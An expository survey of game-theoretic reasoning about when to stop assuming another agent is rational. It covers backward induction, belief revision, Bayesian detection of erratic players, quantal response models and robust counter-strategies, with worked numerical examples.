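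The difficulty lies in the prediction about stage 2. Player 1 stops at once because she expects player 2 to stop at stage 2, since he would expect her to stop at stage 3. But he reaches stage 2 only if she has continued at stage 1, contrary to the argument. At least one of the argument's assumptions about her must then be false, and he has no obvious reason to trust the others. If he thinks the probability that she will continue again is above one-third, he should continue too, because if she does, he can stop at stage 4 for a payoff of 4. And if she thinks there is more than a one-third chance that he will react this way, she should continue at stage 1, and the original prediction is wrong.

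Ken Binmore questioned backward induction on these grounds in 1987. His later paper *Rationality and Backward Induction* gives the claim, as he then understood it, that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward-induction strategies after someone had departed from the expected path. He believed most of his colleagues had come to accept this.

Philip Reny argued that common belief in rationality can become impossible after certain moves. Suppose, for example, that player 1 has continued in the centipede game, and that both players are rational and this is common belief. Player 1 then believes that player 2 would stop at stage 4, so she would stop at stage 3. Player 2 believes this, so he stops at stage 2. But player 1 also believes that he will, so she had no reason to continue, and the assumption contradicts her move. Both players may still be rational, but they cannot have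 all of these beliefs about each other.

Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a related objection in 1989 to the backward induction argument, which recommends defecting in every round of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. They argued that a player who is thinking of cooperating early on can't assume that the common belief in rationality would survive if she did. Without that assumption, she can't be sure that the other player would go on to defect whatever she did, so the argument for defecting from the start is incomplete.

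On the other side, Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality does lead to the backward-induction outcome. His definition of rationality covers every point at which a player might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. We assess each choice using what the player actually knows. In the centipede game, player 2 actually knows that player 1 is rational, so we assess his choice at stage 2 as if he still knew it.

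Critics reply that player 2 would no longer know this if player 1 continued, or at least would not know everything he had known before. Aumann's defenders can answer that the theorem is about players who have common knowledge of rationality, and that such players never continue, so there is no surprise to explain. (Aumann did not claim that actual players usually meet this condition.) But player 1's reason for stopping depends on what would happen if she continued, so we have to consider that case even if it never arises. The main question is whether to analyze it using player 2's initial beliefs or the beliefs he would have after seeing her continue.

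As Asheim (1999) observed, Ben-Porath's analysis led to the opposite conclusion from Aumann's. Ben-Porath showed that players can cooperate in the centipede game even when their rationality is common belief at the start. In the four-stage version, suppose player 2 is certain that player 1 will stop at once, but also believes that if she did continue, she would probably continue again. He therefore plans to continue at stage 2 and stop at stage 4. Player 1 correctly guesses this plan, so she continues at stage 1. He then continues at stage 2, and she stops at stage 3 with a payoff of 3, leaving him with 1.

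He was wrong about her plan, and his reaction to the surprise lost him a point, but at every stage he chose the best option given what he believed. He could also have been certain at the start that she was rational, that she thought he was rational, and so on. Ben-Porath's result therefore supports the critics if the players' beliefs about rationality have to hold only at the start.

Ben-Porath also found conditions that rule this out. Roughly, each player must have given some probability to the other's actual plan and beliefs. There must also be common belief that they did so, and common belief about which possibilities each player takes seriously. The players then reach a Nash equilibrium outcome, which in the centipede game means player 1 stops at once. Player 2 could make his mistake above because he had given no probability to player 1's actual plan. If he had given it some, he would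 have updated when she continued, expected her to stop at stage 3, and stopped at stage 2.

### Two ways to defend stopping at once

Defenders of backward induction don't have to assume that beliefs never change. They can assume instead that player 2 looks for the most sophisticated explanation of what he has seen. Battigalli called this the best-rationalization principle. At the lowest level of sophistication, a player is simply rational. At the next, she also strongly believes that her opponent is rational. At each further level, she also strongly believes that her opponent has reached the level before it. When a move rules out the highest level, player 2 falls back to the highest one that still fits.

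In the centipede game, player 2 at first expects player 1 to be sophisticated enough to stop at once. If she continues, he gives up that belief, but she may still be rational and believe that he is rational. Perhaps she wrongly expected him to continue at stage 2. In that case she will stop at stage 3, because she knows he would stop at stage 4. So he stops at stage 2, and since she can foresee this, she stops at stage 1.

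A strong belief in player 1's rationality would not have been enough. She could be rational and also plan to continue at stage 3 if she thought there was at least a one-third chance that player 2 would carelessly pass up the 4 and let her have 5. Player 2 could accept this explanation and continue at stage 2. To rule it out, he has to prefer explanations in which she believes he is rational. Battigalli and Siniscalchi acknowledge that the principle "embodies rather strong assumptions" about how players revise their beliefs, and they do not recommend it for every situation.

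The alternative is to treat her move as a mistake that gives no information about the rest of the game. Battigalli and De Vito show that this requires each player to believe, whatever has happened, that the others have optimal plans and will follow them from now on. It also requires these beliefs to be common. In games where players take turns, see every move and have no relevant ties between payoffs, these assumptions lead to backward-induction plans and to the corresponding beliefs about other players. An unexpected move does not contradict the assumptions, because they concern players' plans and what they will do next. Balkenborg and Winter (1997) described an earlier, related idea, "forward knowledge of rationality", which they considered almost the same as backward induction.

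This defence works if a single mistake is uninformative. In the centipede game, player 2 can allow for a second mistake, since stopping at stage 2 is right as long as he thinks the chance of player 1 continuing at stage 3 is below one-third. But player 1 may have continued on purpose, giving up a small sum for the chance of a larger one. The critics objected that player 2 cannot know whether the move was a mistake or deliberate. Each defence answers this by adding an assumption that does not follow from rationality alone.

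### When the rules give the same outcome

The two defences agree about the centipede game, but they do not always agree about how player 2 should respond. Reny devised a game with the same order of moves and different payoffs:

| Stage | Who chooses | Payoffs for stopping (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 3, 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 0, 3 |
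| Nobody stops | | 4, 0 |

Under backward induction, both players again stop at every stage. Suppose player 1 continues at stage 1. If this was a slip, player 2 should expect her to stop at stage 3, which would leave him with 1, so he should stop at stage 2 and take 2. But if she continued on purpose and is rational, she can't be planning to stop at stage 3, because that would give her 2 and she has already turned down 3. She must be hoping for the 4 at the end. Battigalli and De Vito call such a player a "simpleton", since she is counting on player 2 to turn down 3 and take nothing. Player 2 should then continue, let her continue at stage 3, and stop at stage 4 to get 3.

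Player 1 gets 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. So if she is rational, she takes the 3 at once whichever response she foresees, and player 2 never has to make the choice that the rules disagree about.

The table compares what player 2 may do after a surprising first move in the three games. One row covers the case where player 2 strongly believes only that player 1 is rational. In the other rows, the players also reason about each other's use of the rule.

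| Rule | Player 1 enters instead of taking 2 | Player 1 continues in the centipede game | Player 1 continues in Reny's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong belief in rationality** | L | Stop or continue | Continue |
| **Best rationalization** | L | Stop | Continue |
| **Belief in future rationality** | L or R | Stop | Stop |
| **Trembling hand, R expected beforehand** | R | Stop | Stop |
| **Initial belief** | L or R | Stop or continue | Stop or continue |

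Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that forward and backward reasoning lead to the same outcome throughout one class of games. In these games, the players move one at a time, see every earlier move, know the payoffs, and are never indifferent between two different endings. If the players also consider every possible belief about each other, enough levels of best rationalization produce the backward-induction outcome. The two kinds of reasoning can still disagree about what would happen after a deviation, as they do in Reny's game.

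The game with the outside option is not in this class, because the players move simultaneously after player 1 enters. In this game, the choice of rule affects the outcome. If both players use forward induction, player 1 enters and gets 3. If player 2 would treat entry as a slip and play R, player 1 stays out and both get 2.

Battigalli and Friedenberg found that several of the standard results survive when players can rule out some beliefs, as they do under a convention such as "lady's choice". The first player still stops at once in a centipede game of any length, and players still defect throughout a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. These results assume that players keep their strong beliefs in each other's rationality, and in each other's strong beliefs, for as long as the moves allow, so they answer Pettit and Sugden only for players who revise their beliefs in this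 way.

Battigalli and Friedenberg proved that in turn-taking games more generally, under a mild condition on ties, the outcome is one that some Nash equilibrium also produces. It may not be the backward-induction outcome. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob get 3 each if they keep continuing and 2 each if Ann stops immediately. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob would stop at his turn, and Bob cannot imagine her believing anything else. Ann then stops immediately and both get 2, even though both are rational and their interests coincide. If she had continued, Bob would have had to conclude that she was irrational. He might then have expected her to stop foolishly at her next turn, which would have made stopping first his best reply.

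Another source of disagreement is how closely a player's beliefs after one surprise must fit the beliefs he would have had after another. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili compared three requirements. The loosest only requires players to update their beliefs whenever they can. The other two also require a player to hold the same beliefs about his opponents whenever he has the same information about them, and the strictest adds further constraints. All three led to the same predictions under forward induction. They argue that the same is true for reasoning based on initial belief and for backward reasoning, although conventions that restrict beliefs could change this. So the hypothesis a player keeps after a surprise usually matters more for predicting behaviour than how closely his beliefs fit together.

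### What would refute the default

If player 2 strongly believes that player 1 is rational, he should give up that belief only when no rational plan fits what she has done. In the game with the outside option, he should therefore keep the belief when she enters and give it up if she then plays B.

Even this depends on what player 2 knows about her goals. Suppose player 1 adds *w* times player 2's payoff to her own. If she expects him to play R, entering and playing B is worth 1 + 3*w* to her, compared with 2 + 2*w* for staying out. Her behaviour makes sense if *w* is above 1, meaning she cares more about his payoff than her own. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's framework allows for uncertainty about payoffs, but someone has to specify the possible goals. If player 2 rules out values of *w* above 1 in advance, entering and playing B is inconsistent with her being rational.

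Under best rationalization, a player gives up his assumptions one level at a time. When player 1 continues in Reny's game, player 2 can no longer think that she believes he is rational, but he can still think that she is rational. If she then stops at stage 3, he has to give up that assumption too, because she has taken 2 after turning down 3. In the centipede game, no sequence of moves by player 1 would force him to give it up. Stopping at once, stopping at stage 3 and never stopping are each the best plan under some belief about player 2, so the most he ever has to conclude is that she misjudged him.

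With initial belief, a player may give up the default after any move to which he had assigned zero probability, even if the move was sensible. After player 1 enters, player 2 may decide that she is irrational, even though hoping for 3 would explain her choice, or he may continue to think that she is rational. The rule gives no guidance on which to choose.

Belief in future rationality is much harder to overturn because it places no conditions on past choices. If player 1 enters and plays B, player 2 may conclude that she made a mistake, but he would still have to expect her to choose rationally in any further game between them. The same would be true after ten such mistakes. A future choice could conflict with his belief, but once she has made it, it is a past choice and the belief no longer applies to it.

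Selten's trembling-hand model is compatible with any sequence of moves, because any move might be a slip, but it makes some sequences much less likely than others. If slips are independent and happen 1% of the time, the probability of two in a row is 1 in 10,000. Seeing two in a row gives an observer reason to ask whether the player makes mistakes more often than the observer assumed, or is making odd moves deliberately. Selten's model rules out both explanations, because it assumes that slips are always rare, independent and unintended.

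## How much erratic behaviour is enough

To decide when to stop treating bad moves as slips, an observer has to compare the probability that a rational player slipped with the probability that the player is erratic and was behaving normally.

A model that allows for no slips is too brittle. Suppose column, in Ginsberg's original game, believes that a minimally rational row player never plays B. After a single B, column must conclude that row is erratic. No later run of good moves can change that, because the probability that row is rational is now zero, and Bayes' rule can only multiply it. If rational players in fact play B by mistake 2% of the time, a third of them will do so at least once in 20 rounds, and column will conclude that they are erratic. If column has not allowed for erratic players either, it can't update at all. Statisticians who fit models of play to experimental data call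 this the zero-likelihood problem. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) points out that a model avoids it if every option has some positive probability.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of row players are erratic and play B half the time. The other 95% are sound, meaning they are minimally rational but play B by mistake 2% of the time. Column plays the game repeatedly with one row player and observes its moves.

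Before the first round, the probability that row is erratic is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. An erratic player is 25 times as likely as a sound one to play B (0.5/0.02), so one B raises the odds to 25 to 19, a probability of about 57%. A second B raises them to 625 to 19, or about 97%. Each A is much weaker evidence that row is sound. It divides the odds by only 1.96, because a sound player plays A 98% of the time and an erratic one 50%.

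To choose its move, column needs the probability that row will play B next. If row is erratic with probability *e*, the probability of B is 0.5*e* + 0.02(1 − *e*), or 0.02 + 0.48*e*. D is worth playing as long as the probability of B is at most 20%, which means *e* must be at most 37.5%.

| What column has seen | Chance that row is erratic | Chance of B next | Column's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
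| Nothing yet | 5% | 4.4% | D |
| One B | 57% | 29.3% | C |
| One B, then one A | 40% | 21.3% | C |
| One B, then two As | 26% | 14.2% | D |
| Two Bs | 97% | 48.6% | C |
| Two Bs, then five As | 53% | 27.5% | C |
| Two Bs, then six As | 37% | 19.6% | D |

If row plays B once, column stops assuming that row is minimally rational. Column needs to see two As to resume that assumption after one B, and six after two Bs, whatever the order of the moves. Each B cancels out nearly five As, so over a long series column will come to treat row as erratic if row plays B more than about 17% of the time.

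These answers depend heavily on the assumptions, so the next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last two columns give the number of consecutive As the column player must see before D is the better choice again. A zero means the column player never had reason to stop playing D.

| Change to the example | Chance that row is erratic after one B | Highest chance at which D pays | As needed after one B | As needed after two Bs |
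|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 57% | 37.5% | 2 | 6 |
| **1% of players are erratic** | 20% | 37.5% | 0 | 4 |
| **20% of players are erratic** | 86% | 37.5% | 4 | 9 |
| **Sound players slip 10% of the time** | 21% | 25% | 0 | 3 |
| **Sound players slip 0.1% of the time** | 96% | 40% | 6 | 15 |
| **A wrong prediction costs 9, not 4** | 57% | 17% | 3 | 8 |
| **A wrong prediction costs 1, not 4** | 57% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

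The slip rate strongly affects how much column can learn from a single B. One B is nearly conclusive evidence of an erratic player if sound players almost never slip, but weak evidence if they slip one time in ten. At that higher rate, column also has less room for erratic players, because sound players' slips alone use up half of the 20% rate of B it can tolerate.

Raising the stakes changes how column should act, but not what it should believe about row. If column would lose no more from a wrong prediction than it would gain from a right one, it can keep playing D even against a player it knows to be erratic, because that player still chooses A half the time. If the loss is more than about 22 times the gain, D is a mistake even before row has done anything odd. A single cut-off such as "two strikes" therefore can't settle both whether an agent is erratic and whether to keep relying on the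 default.

The example also assumes that slips are independent, which is often the weakest assumption in practice. A row player that has misread the payoff table may play B several times because of that one mistake. Suppose a sound player that has just played B repeats the mistake half the time. A second B is then equally likely from a sound player and an erratic one, so column's estimate stays at 57% instead of rising to 97%. Column should still play C in the next round, because either kind of player now has a 50% chance of playing B again. But explaining the table to row would solve the problem only if row is a sound player.

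### Making costly errors rarer

A fixed slip rate treats every mistake alike. In experiments on perception, people asked which of two lights is brighter seldom get it wrong when the difference is large, but they do little better than chance when it is tiny. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied models of this kind of choice to games. In the version that researchers use most, a player chooses option *j* with probability

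exp(*λu*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*λu*ₖ),

where *u*ⱼ is the expected payoff of option *j*, the sum runs over all the player's options, and *λ* measures precision. At *λ* = 0 the player chooses completely at random. As *λ* grows, the probability of choosing anything but the best option shrinks towards zero.

With only two options, if one is worse by an amount *d*, the player picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(*λd*)). In Ginsberg's game, B is worse for row by 2 if column plays D and by 1 if column plays C. A sound row player that plays B 2% of the time when it expects D has a *λ* of about 1.95, so it plays B 12.5% of the time when it expects C. B is therefore much weaker evidence that row is erratic if row expected C. An erratic player is then only 4 times as likely as a sound one to play B, rather than 25 times, and seeing B raises column's probability that row is erratic from 5% to about 17%. If B were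 worse for row by 4, a sound player would play it only about once in 2,400 rounds, and seeing it once would raise that probability from 5% to 98%.

This makes the default a matter of degree. Column can estimate row's *λ* from its moves without sorting it into one of two types. D is then column's better choice if *λ* is at least 0.69 when row expects D, or at least 1.39 when row expects C.

In a quantal response *equilibrium*, each player's expected payoffs take the other's errors into account. With *λ* at 1.95 for both players in Ginsberg's game, row plays A about 97% of the time and column plays D about 84% of the time. Column errs more often because it loses less by erring. Playing C against this row player lowers its expected payoff by less than 1.

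One weakness of the model is that *λ* multiplies the payoffs, so it predicts far fewer errors when they all rise tenfold. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices remained just as variable when the payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. A formula that depends on ratios of payoffs fitted those choices better. An agent should therefore be cautious about assuming that high stakes will make others careful.

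The general theory can also explain too much. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the theory can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any game unless one restricts the form of the errors. Goeree and his co-authors, responding to an earlier version of this result, proposed modest restrictions, the most important being that a player chooses a better option more often than a worse one. In a version of matching pennies with one payoff raised to 9, only a sixth of all possible combinations of choice frequencies satisfy these restrictions. In Ginsberg's game, the restrictions imply that row must play B less than half the time, whatever it expects column to do. A row player that persistently plays B more often than A is therefore not making noisy attempts at its best option.

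### Keeping several models of another agent

Computer scientists faced the same problem when they began to design robots that would meet unfamiliar machines. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995), in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, set out an algorithm called the Recursive Modeling Method, which they had first developed for robots in a nuclear reactor. An agent using it keeps a list of possible models of each other agent, with a probability for each. The models come in three forms:

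- **Intentional:** the other agent is rational. The model includes its payoffs and its own models of everyone else.
- **No-information:** the modeller has no basis for a prediction, so every option is equally likely.
- **Sub-intentional:** the other agent is not rational, and one predicts it from its design or from physics. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's example is a thing that might turn out to be a piece of furniture, which will probably stay where it is.

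An intentional model contains further models, so the structure is nested. The nesting ends with a no-information model, at the point where an agent has no more information about what others think. The algorithm starts at this deepest level and works upwards. At each level, it predicts behaviour under each model and averages the predictions, weighted by the models' probabilities. At the top, the agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

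In their example, two robots are gathering information. Site 1 is worth 2 and site 2 is worth 4. Both robots benefit from everything either finds, but each bears its own travel costs. The first robot's costs are 1 to reach site 1 and 2 to reach site 2, and the second robot's are the reverse. It seems sensible for each to go to its nearer site, which would give the first robot 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. But trees stand between the second robot and site 2, and the first robot estimates only a 10% chance that the second can see past them.

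The first robot therefore keeps two intentional models of the second. If the second robot can see site 2 and has no idea what the first will do, going there is worth 11/3 to it on average, better than any alternative. If it can't see site 2, it knows only of site 1, where the effort of the trip would cancel out the value of the information, so it does best to stay put. The first robot concludes that there is a 10% chance the second will go to site 2 and a 90% chance it will stay put. For the first robot, going to site 1 is then worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 and going to site 2 is worth 2, so it makes the longer trip to site 2 itself.

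*On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2002) describes how an agent can learn by applying Bayes' rule to the models, as column did with two of them in the worked example. In the 1995 formalization, however, an intentional model gives zero probability to all but the best options, so a single slip eliminates it permanently. An agent using this method in repeated encounters should build slips into its intentional models, for instance with the quantal response formula.

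### Odd goals, poor reasoning or missing information

Suppose the first robot sees its partner sitting still. It can now discard the model in which the partner sees site 2, but the partner may be rational and unaware of the site, or it may have broken down. If the first robot started with probabilities of 85% and 5% for these two explanations, they become about 94% and 6%. Their ratio does not change, because both models predicted that the partner would sit still, and a hundred more observations of it sitting still would not change the ratio either.

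The same difficulty arises with goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's good reasoning and all its biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

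Behaviour alone never determines what an agent wants or how well it reasons. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the agent's planner could produce that behaviour whatever the agent wanted. A row player that always plays B might want B for its own sake and reason perfectly, want points but choose whatever brings it the fewest, or want nothing and play B out of habit. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation and still can't tell these explanations apart, so more data on the agent's behaviour wouldn't help.

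Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. "It wants to do whatever it does" needs hardly any information beyond a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of a human being needs much more, including the exact size of every bias. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any explanation, so that the agent is trying to get the opposite of what it wants, gives another explanation that is almost as simple and fits equally well. They acknowledge that part of this argument is informal, since nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable explanation.

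The result is less damaging to column than it first appears, because column only wants to know how often row will play B. If two explanations agree about what row would do in every possible situation, column doesn't need to choose between them. (A helper who wanted to give row what it desires would have a much bigger problem.) But column has only seen row in a few situations, and explanations that agree about those can disagree about the next one. So column has to assume something about which goals and mistakes are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

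It also shows a limit of the quantal response model. An observer who doesn't know row's payoffs and assumes that row makes only random errors will conclude from a long series of Bs that row likes B. Random error explains occasional mistakes but not systematic ones, and human biases are largely systematic.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Once column has made some assumptions of this kind, it can look for situations where the remaining explanations make different predictions. Row might, for example, have played B for one of three reasons. It might be generous, and value column's payoff as much as its own. Then A is always worth 4 to it in total, while B is worth 7 against C and 1 against D. It might have swapped the row labels when reading the table, so that B looks dominant. Or it might be erratic in the sense of the worked example. The table shows what each kind of player does,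 apart from occasional slips.

| Why row played B | If row knows column will play C | If row knows column will play D | After someone corrects its reading of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | B | A | No change |
| **Misread the table** | B | B | A in both cases |
| **Erratic** | B half the time | B half the time | No change |

By watching row play against C, column could never tell whether row is generous or has misread the table. It can find out in one round by telling row in advance that column will play D. This works because column controls what row knows when it chooses, and so can rule out missing information as an explanation. The first robot could do the same by telling its partner about site 2. If the partner then goes there, the first robot can go to site 1 and get 5 instead of 2. If the partner still doesn't move, a breakdown becomes much more likely, provided that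 the partner received and understood the message. *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 2001) defines the value of a message as the resulting change in the sender's expected payoff, and allows for the possibility that the other side won't understand it.

Repeating the tests makes it less likely that an erratic row player will be mistaken for a generous one. An erratic player will respond to one pair of tests exactly as a generous one would (B against C, A against D) a quarter of the time, but it will do so in all of five pairs less than once in a thousand attempts.

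Before the game, column can also ask row what it wants, but the answer is not decisive. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions, and that some people revise their view of what is rational after hearing an argument. Row may also gain by misdescribing its goals. For instance, a selfish player could pretend to be generous during low-stakes tests so that it can exploit column later. So the tests narrow down the explanations column considered, but they can't rule out ones it never thought of.

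### When rational opponents are unpredictable

A failed prediction doesn't always count against the other agent's rationality. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games, rational players can't learn to predict each other.

The main example is a version of matching pennies, in which two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. The prizes are small treats such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. Suppose each thinks only about the current round. If the first player is confident that the second will play tails, she plays tails for certain. But if the second player is good at predicting, he expects this and plays heads, so her prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if they choose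 at random with the right probabilities.

Rational players will almost never randomise, because a player does so only if both options are worth exactly the same to him, given his prediction. The history so far is finite, so he could have arrived at only a finite number of predictions, while his liking for each treat could be any number in a range. The probability that the two options are exactly equal is therefore zero, so at least one player makes a bad prediction in every round.

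The full theorem covers players who plan ahead, however patient they are and whatever method they use to learn from each other's moves. It starts with a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise among all their options, then adds small private variations to the payoffs. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other's behaviour. In the published version, this means that predictions are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds, though not necessarily in most of them.

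None of this affects Ginsberg's game, where A is best for row whatever column does. Foster and Young also extend the theorem to games with additional, strictly dominated options. The players still can't predict each other, but they can be sure that a rational opponent won't choose a dominated option. So column should withdraw the default when row makes bad choices, not merely when row is hard to predict. Even when neither player can predict the next move, outsiders may see a clear pattern. Under one simple learning rule, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach those of the equilibrium.

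The theorem also bears on the use of Bayes' rule in the worked example, where column assumed that row was one of two types. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players will learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to satisfy. In matching pennies, for example, each player might first assume that the other plays heads with some fixed probability. But a rational player with that belief will play heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others, which neither player had considered possible. Column has a similar problem if row is reacting to column's own moves.

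### Agents that change

The worked example assumed that row is permanently sound or permanently erratic. Real agents break down, recover, learn and get tired, so an old record can be misleading. Suppose row plays A 50 consecutive times and then becomes erratic. Column would by then be so certain that row is sound that it would need to see twelve consecutive Bs before it stopped playing D.

Gmytrasiewicz's general rule for updating beliefs avoids this. Before using each new observation, the agent allows for the chance that the state of the world has changed since the last one. Suppose that between rounds a sound player has a 1% chance of becoming erratic and an erratic player has a 19% chance of recovering. These rates, again chosen for illustration, keep the overall share of erratic players at 5%. If *e* is the probability that row was erratic in the last round, the probability that row will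 be erratic in the next is 0.81*e* + 0.01(1 − *e*), or 0.01 + 0.8*e*. Column then applies Bayes' rule as before.

Now a good record can never make column completely certain, because the chance that row will be erratic in the next round stays at about 1.7% however long row has played A. One B raises the chance for the following round to 25%, which is still low enough for column to keep playing D. A second B raises it to 72%, and column switches to C, which took twelve bad moves before. Column also forgives faster, since two As bring the chance back below 37.5%. Four rounds in which column saw nothing would also bring it that low, because row would probably have recovered by then.

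The answer depends on the rates of change that the column player assumes. If it sets them too high, it discards useful evidence and treats an agent with a long good record almost like a stranger, and if it sets them too low, it reacts too late. It can estimate these rates only by watching many agents, or one agent for a long time.

The same calculation works for reliability if one counts wrong answers instead of dominated moves. An adviser's accuracy can fall because its sources have gone out of date, even though it reasons as well as before. An agent that relies on an adviser should therefore record wrong answers separately from dominated moves, and separate the records by kind of task if the adviser's accuracy varies between them.

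## How to act once the assumption is withdrawn

When an agent stops assuming that another is rational, its best choice depends on what it now expects the other to do. The table shows the column player's average payoff in Ginsberg's original game for three ways of playing against three kinds of row player.

| Column's strategy | Against a sound player (always A) | Against a coin tosser | Against a player that always picks B |
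|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **C one time in five, otherwise D** | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If column is confident that row chooses its move by tossing a coin, column should play C. But column may know only that its earlier prediction was wrong. Row may still be a rational player that made a mistake, and in that case column loses 1 in every round by playing C.

### Guaranteeing a payoff

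If column plays C with probability *c*, its expected payoff is 2 − *c* when row plays A and 1 + 4*c* when row plays B. As *c* rises, the first falls and the second grows, so the smaller of the two is greatest where they are equal, at *c* = 1/5. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy because it maximises the minimum expected payoff. It gives column 1.8 on average against any row player, even a malicious one, and no other strategy guarantees as much.

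The guarantee holds only if the row player can't see the column player's random choice before moving. A malicious row player that could see it would answer C with A and D with B, so the column player would get 1 every time.

If column withdraws the assumption by mistake and row is minimally rational, maximin play lowers column's payoff by only 0.2 a round. If row really does toss a coin, maximin play lowers it by 1.2 a round, because it protects column against an adversary when row is only choosing at random.

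### Beliefs that don't add up to 1

An agent that is unsure whether another is rational could average over the two cases, but it would then need a probability for each move an irrational player might make. In a theory he first drafted in 1996, Jörn Rothe of the London School of Economics argued that there is often no basis for these probabilities. He proposed non-additive beliefs instead, in which the probabilities of separate possibilities can add up to less than 1.

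Suppose column thinks there is a 30% chance that row is irrational. If column assumed that irrational players toss a coin, it would assign a probability of 85% to A and 15% to B. With non-additive beliefs, it assigns 70% to A and nothing to B, and leaves the other 30% unassigned. It evaluates each strategy by applying that strategy's worst payoff to the unassigned 30%. D is then worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, which is less than the 1.8 from maximin play.

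If *ε* is the chance that the opponent is irrational, a strategy is worth (1 − *ε*) times its payoff against a rational opponent plus *ε* times its worst payoff. In Ginsberg's game, column should therefore play D when *ε* is below 20% and the one-in-five mixture when *ε* is higher. A column player that assumed irrational players toss a coin would instead switch entirely to C once *ε* passed 40%.

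The rule calls for the most caution where a wrong prediction would be disastrous. In one of Rothe's games, the first player can take a guaranteed payoff of 0 or choose an option that yields 1 if the opponent avoids a strictly dominated move and −99 if it doesn't. Under his rule, the first player should take the 0 once the chance of an irrational opponent exceeds 1%.

Rothe's rule assumes that players dislike uncertainty. The usual evidence is the Ellsberg paradox, in which people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with unknown proportions, whichever colour they bet on. Rothe treats this aversion as a fact about people and does not claim that rationality requires it, so an agent without the aversion has less reason to follow the rule.

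The rule also makes it hard to restore the default. Rothe updates beliefs with the Dempster-Shafer formula. If a rational opponent would have made the observed move with probability *σ*, the new value of *ε* is *ε* / (*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*σ*). A rational row player always plays A, so *σ* is 1 and *ε* stays the same after every A. One B raises it to 1 permanently. Even a hundred A's in a row don't lower *ε*, because Rothe assumes nothing about irrational players, and one of them might have played the same moves. To learn from good behaviour, the column player has to assume that irrational players behave well less often than rational ones.

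### Trusting a model of the other agent in part

Sometimes an agent has a record of another agent's mistakes but doesn't fully trust that record. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) explains that an equilibrium strategy in such a two-player game guarantees at least a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game. But a player can often win much more by departing from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

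Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called a restricted Nash response. An agent computes it in four steps:

1. Watch the opponent and record how often it chooses each action in each kind of situation. These frequencies are the model.
2. Choose a number *p* between 0 and 1 for how far to trust the model.
3. Add a hidden chance move at the start of the game. With probability *p*, the opponent must play as the model predicts, and otherwise it can play however it likes.
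4. Find an equilibrium of this modified game and play one's own part of it.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the third step as making two copies of the game, with only the opponent knowing which copy is being played. The result is ordinary equilibrium play when *p* is 0 and a best reply to the model when *p* is 1. Johanson and his co-authors proved that, for any *p* above 0, the resulting strategy does at least as well against the model as any other strategy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss.

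Column can do the same calculation in Ginsberg's game if it assumes that an unrestricted row player would try to hurt it. If it models row as a coin tosser, it should play the one-in-five mixture while *p* is below 0.4 and C when *p* is higher. If it models row as a player that always picks A, the calculation is the same as Rothe's, with *p* equal to 1 − *ε*. Rothe's player relies partly on the opponent's rationality, while the poker player relies partly on a record of the opponent's mistakes.

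Assuming that row would try to hurt column is too pessimistic for a game like Ginsberg's, where the players' interests only partly conflict. Damer and Gini developed a related method for games of this kind in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*. Their agent sets its confidence in a prediction separately from how much risk it is willing to take.

Johanson and his co-authors tested restricted responses in two-player Texas hold'em. They built one for each of seven poker programs, each with a worst-case loss of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand, the unit used for winnings in the table. For comparison, a player that always folds loses 750.

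| Strategy | Against the program it was built to beat | Average against all eight programs |
|---|---|---|
| **Best replies to a model** | 33 to 2,170 | −148 to 3 |
| **Restricted responses** | 31 to 582 | 43 to 78 |
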